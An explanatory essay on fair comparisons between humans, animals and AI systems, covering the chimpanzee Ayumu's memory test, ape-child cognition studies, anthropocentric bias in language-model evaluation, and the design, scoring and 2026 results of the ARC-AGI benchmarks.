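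In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people practiced, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79%. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students to do better than Ayumu. Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0* quotes their complaint in *Science* that the original claim had spread "widely and uncritically". Collins had helped spread it himself in a 2012 post, "Chimps 1, Humans 0", two years after their complaint appeared.

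The corrected story also needs some caution. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the test online and recorded about 16,500 trials from around 170 people. Among the best players with five numerals, 66 came within 5% of Ayumu's score at 210 milliseconds. But this version was easier because the five numerals were always 1 to 5. Selecting the highest scorers also selects some who were lucky. With nine numerals at that speed, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, or 3%. Roberts and Quillinan cite a report of chimpanzees getting 80% right with eight, and conclude that chimpanzees are still better at the task.

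Among online players, each additional 1,000 trials was associated with a rise of about 11 percentage points in the share of numerals touched correctly, though this may partly be because people who are good at a game tend to keep playing it. Nobody seems to have trained people on eight or nine numerals for as long as the Kyoto chimpanzees have worked with them, so the question remains open for longer sequences.

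The 2007 conclusion has other problems besides practice. Ayumu was the best of the six chimpanzees, and his mother, the best of the three adults, scored below the students' average. His score and those of the practiced students show what a few individuals can do, so they can't be used as estimates for either species. The test may also be a poor measure of working memory. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* reports that chimpanzees performed like seven-year-old children on a task that needs little training, and Collins cites a review that puts them level with children of four or five.

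In their later experiment, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa taught the same six chimpanzees to order the numerals from 1 to 19. The chimpanzees took part on 477 to 630 days, while the six human participants had no special training, so comparing their overall scores would again be unfair. It is fairer to compare how a change in the task affected each species. Both were slower and less accurate with two-digit numerals than with one-digit ones.

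### Apes and two-year-olds

Training matters less if everyone is new to the test. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 unfamiliar tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They wanted to know whether humans are better than other apes at everything or mainly at dealing with one another. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding hidden food or judging which of two amounts is larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct responses:

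| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Working out from a noise where food is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills for learning from their group, and that children use these to develop their other cognitive abilities. A general advantage in intelligence should have shown up in both halves of the test.

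The tie on the physical tasks depends heavily on the tool-use task, which had only one trial per participant but counted for a quarter of the score for understanding causes. Without it, the children would lead the chimpanzees on the physical tasks by about 73% to 67%. Copying counted for a third of the social score, and without it the children's lead on the social tasks would shrink from 38 points to 20. The children's advantage would still be much larger on the social tasks, but the sharp contrast between the physical and social results is partly due to how the tasks were weighted. Herrmann and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that children are better at understanding hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts.

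The same year, the primatologist Christophe Boesch published a general attack on comparisons of this type. In Boesch's *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, he lists five ways in which researchers routinely treat the two species differently. The children live in families, while the apes are captives. The experimenter belongs to the children's species, and so do the materials. The children usually share a room with the experimenter and have a parent beside them, while the apes sit behind a barrier without their mothers. Boesch found 23 recent studies that compared humans with apes and counted how many concluded that humans were superior:

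| Conditions | Studies that found humans superior |
|---|---|
| Barrier for the apes only | 13 of 16 |
| No such barrier | 1 of 7 |
| Parent present for the children only | 11 of 12 |
| No parent present | 3 of 11 |
| Both differences | 10 of 10 |
| Neither | 0 of 5 |

A child on a parent's lap can pick up hints much as Clever Hans did. But these counts don't show that barriers and parents caused the results, because studies with different arrangements may also have asked different questions. A study of how toddlers understand pointing is more likely to need a parent in the room than a study of how adults see shapes. Boesch points out that researchers could settle this by adding trials that change only one condition. As far as he knew, nobody had done so.

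Herrmann and colleagues avoided some of these problems. The children sat behind a window, as some of the apes did, and the apes lived in sanctuaries or a care center with other apes and regular human contact. But each child was accompanied by a parent, who was told not to help, and all the experimenters were human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, using a human partner instead of an ape made no significant difference.

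The deeper disagreement is about upbringing. In *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, Tomasello and Call (2008) replied to Boesch that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence, especially from apes raised by humans, that they have more. This is a good answer to the complaint that captivity makes apes look stupid, but it also supports Boesch's main point, because it means that apes raised differently perform differently. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes chimpanzees that spent their first two years in impoverished conditions. As adults, they did worse at reversal learning than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, although both groups had lived in the same place for the previous six years.

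In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) similarly object to comparing Western European children with apes who have had little experience of European social habits. A child who has watched adults point at things for two years has had a lot of practice for a test about pointing. The 2007 results therefore show a real difference between these children and these apes, but not how much of it would remain if both had grown up in similar ways.

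### An inflated picture of people

Boesch also complained of a double standard about culture. Many researchers won't call an ape tradition cultural until someone proves that the apes learn it by imitation or teaching. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recalls his point that nobody seems to demand this proof for human customs. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term *anthropofabulation* for defining mental abilities by the human case while exaggerating how good humans are at them, a habit that can produce such double standards.

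Measuring people on the same test corrects the exaggeration. Human scores are often lower than testers would have guessed. In METR's study, for example, software maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes that human programmers had written. A critic who dismisses a program because it makes errors on a third of its tasks should first check how often people make errors on the same tasks.

Testers can also unintentionally favor people when they choose test items. In one well-known experiment, researchers cropped photographs until people could only just recognize the object, then cropped them slightly more. People suddenly failed, while a program's accuracy fell only a little. The researchers had chosen the crops by finding where people begin to fail, which made it look as though people and the program see in basically different ways. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) instead chose crops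 by finding where the program begins to fail, and its accuracy then dropped sharply too (*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*).

### Fair tests for machines

Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should separate performance from competence as carefully in machines as they do in infants and animals. He drew three proposals from research on image recognition:

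- *Give machines human limits.* People see sharply only at the center of their gaze, while a program receives every part of an image in equal detail. Researchers can blur the program's input as the eye would before comparing the two.
- *Give people the machine's limits.* A typical image program must choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer "that's just colored static". When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such meaningless images and made them choose from the same kind of list, people picked the program's label more often than chance would predict.
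- *Give each a task that suits it,* as researchers did for the chimpanzee Nim when they taught him to sign instead of speak.

A study of language models illustrates the last proposal. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Comparing the probabilities a model gave the two sentences produced different and often better results than asking it which sentence was better. Comparing probabilities is the fairest method for the model, but researchers can't use it on people because they can't read such probabilities from a person.

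Andrew Lampinen's study from 2023 is the closest counterpart to the story of Ayumu. Earlier researchers had compared people with language models on sentences like this one:

*The dogs that the girl that the teachers like walks are barking.*

The test-taker has to choose "walks" over "walk" because the girl is doing the walking, although "teachers" is the nearer noun. With two options, guessing is right 50% of the time. People did better than the models, and the researchers took this as a sign that models can't handle nested grammar as reliably as humans.

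But as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* explains, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no explanation. Lampinen gave large models a prompt with a few examples, which was still much less than the people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, and handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. When he reanalyzed the human data, he found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them.

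The models might have learned the rule from the examples rather than already knowing it. However, a handful of sentences seems too few to learn nested grammar from scratch, and success on deeper nesting is hard to explain as copying the examples. But the models had learned from far more text than any person reads. The study removes the evidence for a human advantage on this task, but it does not show that humans and models process such sentences in the same way.

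### Two ways of favoring the human case

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes two mistakes that lead testers to underrate models. The first, *auxiliary oversight*, is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability. The cause may instead be an *auxiliary factor*, something that affects performance but isn't part of that ability, such as missing instructions or too little computing. The paper describes an experimental model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about glow sticks in jars, where someone "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few steps of internal calculation, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when given more steps.

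A less familiar auxiliary factor is interference inside the model. Researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. At one stage, a network had developed a general method but still got new sums wrong because answers it had memorized earlier interfered with it. Its scores improved when further training removed the memorized answers. The researchers had to look inside the network to learn this, because the scores alone couldn't show that it had a general method.

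The second mistake, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a machine's success because it was achieved in a way that people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf instead judge a method by how general it is. They say a model can add if its method works for any numbers, even if that method is nothing like the one taught in school. A table of memorized sums wouldn't count, because it is useless for sums that are not in the table.

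This test is useful, but it makes it more important to consider the method used. To decide whether a strange method is general, a researcher has to understand it or try it on very different problems. People's methods are also a poor guide to what a task requires. Funke and colleagues showed that a network may not need feedback connections like those in the brain to solve certain visual puzzles, although some researchers had suggested that these puzzles require them.

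One objection is that the human case is the right standard, because models learn from human writing and humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language. Millière and Rathkopf accept the human case as a place to start looking but not as a requirement. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, add that assumptions based on humans can limit what researchers try. The assumptions they question include that models should be tested on benchmarks made for people and that models have to reason in words. The model that solved the glow-stick sentence did its extra calculation without producing words.

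### Children and programs in the same arena

Some researchers try to make comparisons fairer by putting all participants in the same simulated world. *Exploring Exploration* (2020) describes a setup in which children explore mazes using a controller with the same four actions that the program has. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a small virtual arena with seven types of object, where programs face tasks modeled on animal experiments, such as going around a barrier to reach food. The designers kept the tests for their first competition secret so that nobody could train a program on the exact tasks. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a newer version with several thousand ready-made tasks.

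In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues published the first direct comparison between humans and programs in this arena. They compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 programs from the competition. Children and programs did about equally well at simply finding their way to the food. The children did significantly better at making detours, at working out where food must be by ruling out other places, and at remembering objects that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly at using tools.

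Like the lemurs' success on the easier task, the equal scores on simple navigation suggest that the programs could see the arena and steer, so the harder tasks probably exposed some other weakness. But the two groups had very different preparation. The programs had trained in the arena, while the children had years of experience with objects that continue to exist when out of sight.

The programs date from 2019, so their results don't show what current systems can do. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models in the same arena without training them for it. These models also did worse than the children, but AI has changed a great deal since then.

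### When a failure counts

If a tester can always blame a failure on the test, it may seem impossible to show that an animal or a machine lacks an ability. Macphail's hypothesis has this problem. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is sympathetic to the hypothesis, concedes that nobody may ever be able to disprove it, because nobody can be sure that all the test conditions suited the species.

However, a particular excuse can usually be tested by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the result improves. Bastos and Taylor give the example of apes that had to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. The apes did badly when they had to push the food away with a tool, but learned much faster when researchers let them pull it toward themselves, so the excuse was a good one. Letting Nim sign, by contrast, didn't help him with grammar.

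Repeated failures can justify confidence even if they never amount to proof. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a system has an ability and that it lacks it. Suppose also that each new version of the test has a 30% chance of revealing the ability if it exists, and never gives a false success. After k independent failures,

P(the ability exists) = 0.7ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ + 1)

which is 41% after one failure and about 3% after ten. If all ten versions share the same obstacle, such as an unreadable font, the answer stays at 41%. Ten very different tests therefore tell us much more than ten similar ones.

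Allowances also must not supply the ability being tested. This is the difficulty in a dispute about puzzles like "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Models had matched average human performance on these, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that they did worse when the puzzle used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting along the letters, which the models did badly. They reported that a model allowed to write and run code could solve the new puzzles.

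If the code only counts, it is like a ruler given to a student in a geometry exam. If the code also finds the pattern, the model may still be solving the puzzle by writing the program, but the tester has to check that the program works for other puzzles. Testers can therefore settle the dispute by experiment, for example by giving the models a tool that only counts letters. If the models fail even with such a tool, more time and clear examples, anyone who still insists that they can reason by analogy should have to name another obstacle and a way to remove it.

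### A checklist for a fair comparison

The cases above suggest some questions to ask about any claim that one species, or a machine, is better than another at something:

1. *What is the ability?* A chimpanzee's guess about what a human knows may not show how well it understands other chimpanzees.
2. *Did both sides get comparable instructions, examples and practice?* Ayumu's rivals and the first language models in the grammar test did not.
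3. *Could both sides see the task, respond to it and care about the result?* A tester should vary whatever can't be made equal.
4. *Could either side have used a hint, or known the answers already?*
5. *Whose strengths and weaknesses determined the items?*
6. *Can the losing side do an easier task with the same controls and rewards?* If it can, those are less likely to explain the failure.
7. *Who represents each side?* It is misleading to compare one side's champion with the other's average, or with an imagined ideal.
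8. *What result would make the tester give up each excuse?*

Few comparisons will satisfy every item. Experience is especially hard to equalize, since no one can give a chimpanzee a student's childhood or limit a trained language model to what a student has read. A tester can still record how each side's score rises with practice on a task that is new to both. In the memory test, the tester would report Ayumu's and the students' scores after 50, 500 and 5,000 trials, to show how good each became and how much practice it took.

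## Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of intelligence should measure how much practice a system needs to become good at something. He thought skill alone was a poor guide because developers can produce it by giving a system enormous amounts of practice or by building human knowledge into it. OpenAI Five, for example, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could use fewer than 20 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public being able to play against it, some people had found reliable ways to win. IBM built human knowledge into its chess computer Deep Blue by having grandmasters help refine the formula it used to evaluate positions.

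One of the two clerks described earlier learned the accounting software in an afternoon, and the other took three months. Chollet would count the first as the more efficient learner, unless she had already used a similar program for years. To compare them, we need to know what each could do at the start and how much practice each has had since.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet turned this idea into a formula. In outline, it is

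intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × S × G / (P + E) ]

where

- w is the weight someone gives to the task,
- S is the level of skill the system reaches,
- G is the *generalization difficulty*, the share of the solution that goes beyond what the training examples alone would teach,
- P is the share of the solution that the system already had before training,
- E is the relevant information that the system received during training, as a fraction of the information in the solution.

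On a task with G = 0.6 and with w and S set to 1, a system that starts with 0.1 of the solution and needs another 0.2 from training scores 0.6/0.3 = 2. A system that starts with 0.1 and needs 0.5 scores 1. The first system would also score 1 if its developers had built in 0.4 at the start. A fact that a system has to see ten times before learning it counts ten times toward E, so slow learners score lower. If the training examples already teach everything the test requires, G is 0 and even a perfect performance scores 0.

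Nobody can compute this formula exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on the length of the shortest program. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their weights. Chollet chose the range of tasks that people face, since he thinks a scale of intelligence only has meaning relative to a range of tasks.

Language models raise a further problem, because nobody knows how much of the solution to a new puzzle a model has already learned from its training text. If all that text counts as experience, a model that learns a new game in minutes may still get a very low score for learning efficiency. If only experience in the game counts, the score doesn't account for any help the model got from its training text. The same question arises for people, who start a new game with abilities they have from evolution and childhood.

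The formula can also seem to penalize knowledge. If a chemist and a beginner both learn a new laboratory technique in a day, the beginner scores higher because they started with less knowledge. That makes sense for a measure of learning ability, but a laboratory would still hire the chemist for what they already know.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Along with the formula, Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed to make test-takers' prior knowledge and experience roughly equal. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an easy task, a blue shape might slide until it touches a red line. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The rules draw only on *core knowledge*, which people have without schooling, such as the idea that objects persist and collide. Every task has a different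 rule, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

Developers could still give a system some skill at these tasks by building in human knowledge or training it on similar puzzles. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a very small model, trained from scratch only on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them, that solved about 76% of the public tasks. Training and testing took just over four hours on one chip. Few people would call that model generally intelligent, and the same approach solved only about 17% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2.

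General-purpose language models barely improved on ARC-AGI-1 for years, from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). But OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training tasks, and Chollet's team had no version without that training to compare it with.

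The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that people take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%. In the 2026 contest, the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%, according to results released on December 4 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The winning team's system worked without internet access, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

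Cheap methods can solve some tasks even in this version. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that fit the examples, using pattern detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13% of the public tasks, about as well as the third-best contest entries of the previous year, at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent per task.

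ARC Prize believes that leading models had, deliberately or not, learned the format of these puzzles. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, even though it received the grids as plain numbers and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. ARC's own files assign those colors to those numbers, so Gemini 3 had seen ARC material in training. That alone is weak evidence about its score, since the color code appears in a lot of public software and knowing it doesn't solve any puzzle.

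The more serious possibility is mass practice, in which a company has a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, nearly all the private puzzles would closely resemble ones the model had already solved. This differs from ordinary contamination because the model never sees a test item. It is closer to the case of Cognizant's small model, but on a much larger scale.

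### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

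The designers tried to make earlier knowledge useless. They banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs put together. They also tested whether players could win by luck. Random play was supposed to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although the easy first levels could be an exception. In one game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

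Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for a contest in which programs run offline. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so that training on the public games helps less. The games used to test commercial models could still leak, because testing a model means sending them to its maker's servers.

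### Scoring one game

ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's actions. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI agent took, the level's score is

(h / a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more because they combine everything the player has learned. Suppose a game has five levels with weights from 1 to 5. An agent matches the human baseline on the first three, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth:

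| Level | Weight | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The game score is 7/15, or about 47%. Without the squaring it would be 8/15, or 53%. The final benchmark score is the average over all games. (ARC Prize's own example also has five levels, but the public games have between six and ten.)

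An agent can earn extra credit on a level by using fewer actions than people do, but the *ARC-AGI-3* report gives two different limits on that credit. Its text says a level can score at most 115%, while its equation, min(1.15, h/a)², caps the ratio of human to agent actions before squaring it, which allows a score of about 132%. The scoring code would show which limit ARC Prize applies.

The limit doesn't affect the example above, but it can change a score substantially. An agent that needs half as many actions as humans on levels 1 to 4 and twice as many on level 5 would score 85% if the limit is 115%, and 96.5% if the limit is 132%. A second rule prevents extra credit from making up for unfinished levels. An agent that completes four of the five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it is.

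ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. ARC Prize says this makes a negligible difference, since such a slow agent would earn at most 4% for that level anyway. But if stopping ends the whole game, as the wording suggests, the agent also loses its chance at the later levels. Suppose an agent needs six times the human number of actions to understand level 1 but would match people on the other four. It would get 0 instead of the 93% it would have scored without the cutoff. This is harsh, because a test of learning should give some credit for mastery after a slow start.

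### How ARC Prize built the human baseline

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing center in San Francisco, gave them 90 minutes, and paid them $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions. The report counts 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

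ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person solves all of them. Across the 25 public games, people completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of the 12 who tried another did. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48%. ARC Prize's figures therefore contradict Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, written in July, that humans reliably score above 90%.

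At first, the second-best player on each level set the baseline. ARC Prize changed this to the median player in April 2026, mainly to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and an unlucky one could rule out the shortest solution and ruin their score. ARC Prize also raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

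The "median player" is the median among people who finished the level. In one game, 6 of 12 testers reached the end, so the fourth-best player sets the baseline for the last level, and only a third of the testers did that well. In five of the public games, only two or three people finished, so the second-best player still sets the baseline for the last level, as before the change. Different people can set the baseline for different levels, so possibly nobody matched it on every level of a game.

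These choices make the baseline stricter than an average person's performance. Test conditions also differed between people and models. People saw a picture, while models received the grid as text. People had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, but models had no limit on thinking time between moves, because only actions count toward the score. ARC Prize says neither side had an informational advantage. OpenAI points out that models aren't told how the test will score them, so they have no particular reason to save moves.

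### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although it had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Alberto noted that if the trend continued, the test would be saturated by the end of the year, but it was saturated in less than two months.

These are some of the results since March. They come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, its posts about individual models, OpenAI and Faisal:

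| Model | Month | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's page doesn't say which harness produced Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%. It presumably belongs in the last column, since Faisal gives 81.2% as the standard score.)

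ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the organization changed the prompt in its "standard harness" in spring to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. Some of the rise since March may come from that change.

GPT-6 Astra finished the games, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. Under the scoring rules, extra credit on some levels can make up for a weaker one in the same game. A score of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee that a model matched or beat the median human on every level, although ARC Prize had said earlier that it would.

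Astra was more efficient than people when measured by moves, but much less efficient when measured by money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $15 a game, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### Which score belongs to the model

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July and published the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

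GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called *compaction*, summarized a long history instead of cutting it off as the official harness does. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text.

Some coverage compared scores from different tests. The 7.8% came from the private games, so 38.3% should be compared with 13.3% instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, mixing public and private games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's first report compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without saying that the two runs used different harnesses.

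In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two setups. The standard harness passed on only the notes the model saved, while a "provider adapter" preserved its hidden reasoning and used compaction. The adapter affected the score far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

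The best reason to prefer the standard score is that it treats every company's model alike. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher when the adapters are used. ARC Prize also worries that people can put their own intelligence into a harness. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but in yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize itself released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. Arguably, a generally intelligent system should also be able to write itself good notes, and Claude Fable 5.2 evidently writes better ones than GPT-6.2 Astra.

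OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that customers use them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The two settings also contain no information about the games, so the complaint about the Duke harness doesn't apply. Chollet largely agreed. The Decoder reports that he considers general settings fair if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He accepted that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

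The adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people. The testers in San Francisco could remember their plans from one move to the next, and nobody would have accepted a human baseline from players who couldn't. The standard score is more useful for comparing models on equal terms, or for finding out how well a model performs when it has to manage its own memory. Both scores measure a model together with a harness, so an announcement that gives only one should say which harness produced it.

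### Whether training for the format explains the scores

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns during a game, but unlike Chollet's definition, it doesn't account for what the system knew beforehand. It relies on the games being so new that earlier experience hardly helps. If a company had trained its model on thousands of similar games, the model would look like a fast learner even though its skill came from that training.

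This may account for some of the progress. Every game has a clear winning condition, so a company could invent similar games and train on them by reinforcement learning. Scores at several companies rose from below 10% to above 95% within a few months. The contest shows how much deliberate preparation can achieve without a leading commercial model, since entries have to run offline. In a preview contest in 2025, the winning entry scored 12.58% on hidden games, mainly by predicting which actions would change the screen. By December 2026, a system that Tufa Labs built for the contest had scored 72.56% on the fully private games.

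Astra may have used few actions because it had seen many games of this type or because it thought carefully before each move. Either would reduce the moves wasted on exploring. Similarly, the logical rules it wrote down could be a general way of understanding anything unfamiliar or a routine it had practiced.

Other evidence counts against special training as the explanation. The private games differ from the public ones by design, and one contest entrant found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly, according to ARC Prize (2026). Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial failure came from the harness, so the later jump in ability was smaller than it looked. The same months also brought great progress in mathematics and other fields where nobody was training for grid games.

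The results page shows that skill at the older puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 transfers poorly to the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Either the games require something that the puzzles don't, or these models had been trained on puzzles and not on games.

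Testers could distinguish between the two explanations with a different kind of unfamiliar task, such as learning an invented card game from an opponent who never explains the rules. If leading models learned the game about as quickly as people do, special training on grid games would be a poor explanation of their ARC-AGI scores. The designers would have to keep the format secret until the test, because companies could train their models on a published format.

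### The "AGI era" and ARC-AGI-4

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and Greg Brockman has spoken of an "AGI era". But according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, ARC Prize calls ARC-AGI-3 a limited test in closed environments and says that saturating it does not prove AGI.

ARC Prize's position is consistent with its definition of AGI, which is the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, one clear failure shows that a system is not AGI, but success at one type of game does not show that it can learn every other skill. The position could still look like the AI effect, in which critics dismiss a test as soon as a machine passes it, because earlier in 2026 ARC Prize had published its human results with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." But ARC Prize had also said in its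 report, before any model did well, that it would need new versions of the test as AI improved.

Still, ARC Prize can't treat the old scores as strong evidence and the new ones as no evidence. If a score below 1% made it less likely that a model was an AGI, a score near 100% has to make it more likely. How much more depends on how likely a narrower system is to get the same score. That chance was small in March, when people knew of no such system, but it is larger now that offline contest entries score above 70%.

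Brockman's phrase is hard to assess because it could mean several things. If an AGI era is a period when AI systems learn some unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do, the ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that it has begun. If it requires systems that can learn *any* human skill, the test covers far too little, because its games take people only a few minutes, involve no other people, and are always designed to have a solution.

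ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, will address that last limitation. Faisal reports that it targets what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In their view, the mathematical results of 2026 came from the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, including planning, memory and exploration, and AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. The new test will be harder to score. Designers can easily check whether a player has reached the last level of a game, but to give credit for a new idea, they will need a way to recognize one they hadn't thought of themselves.
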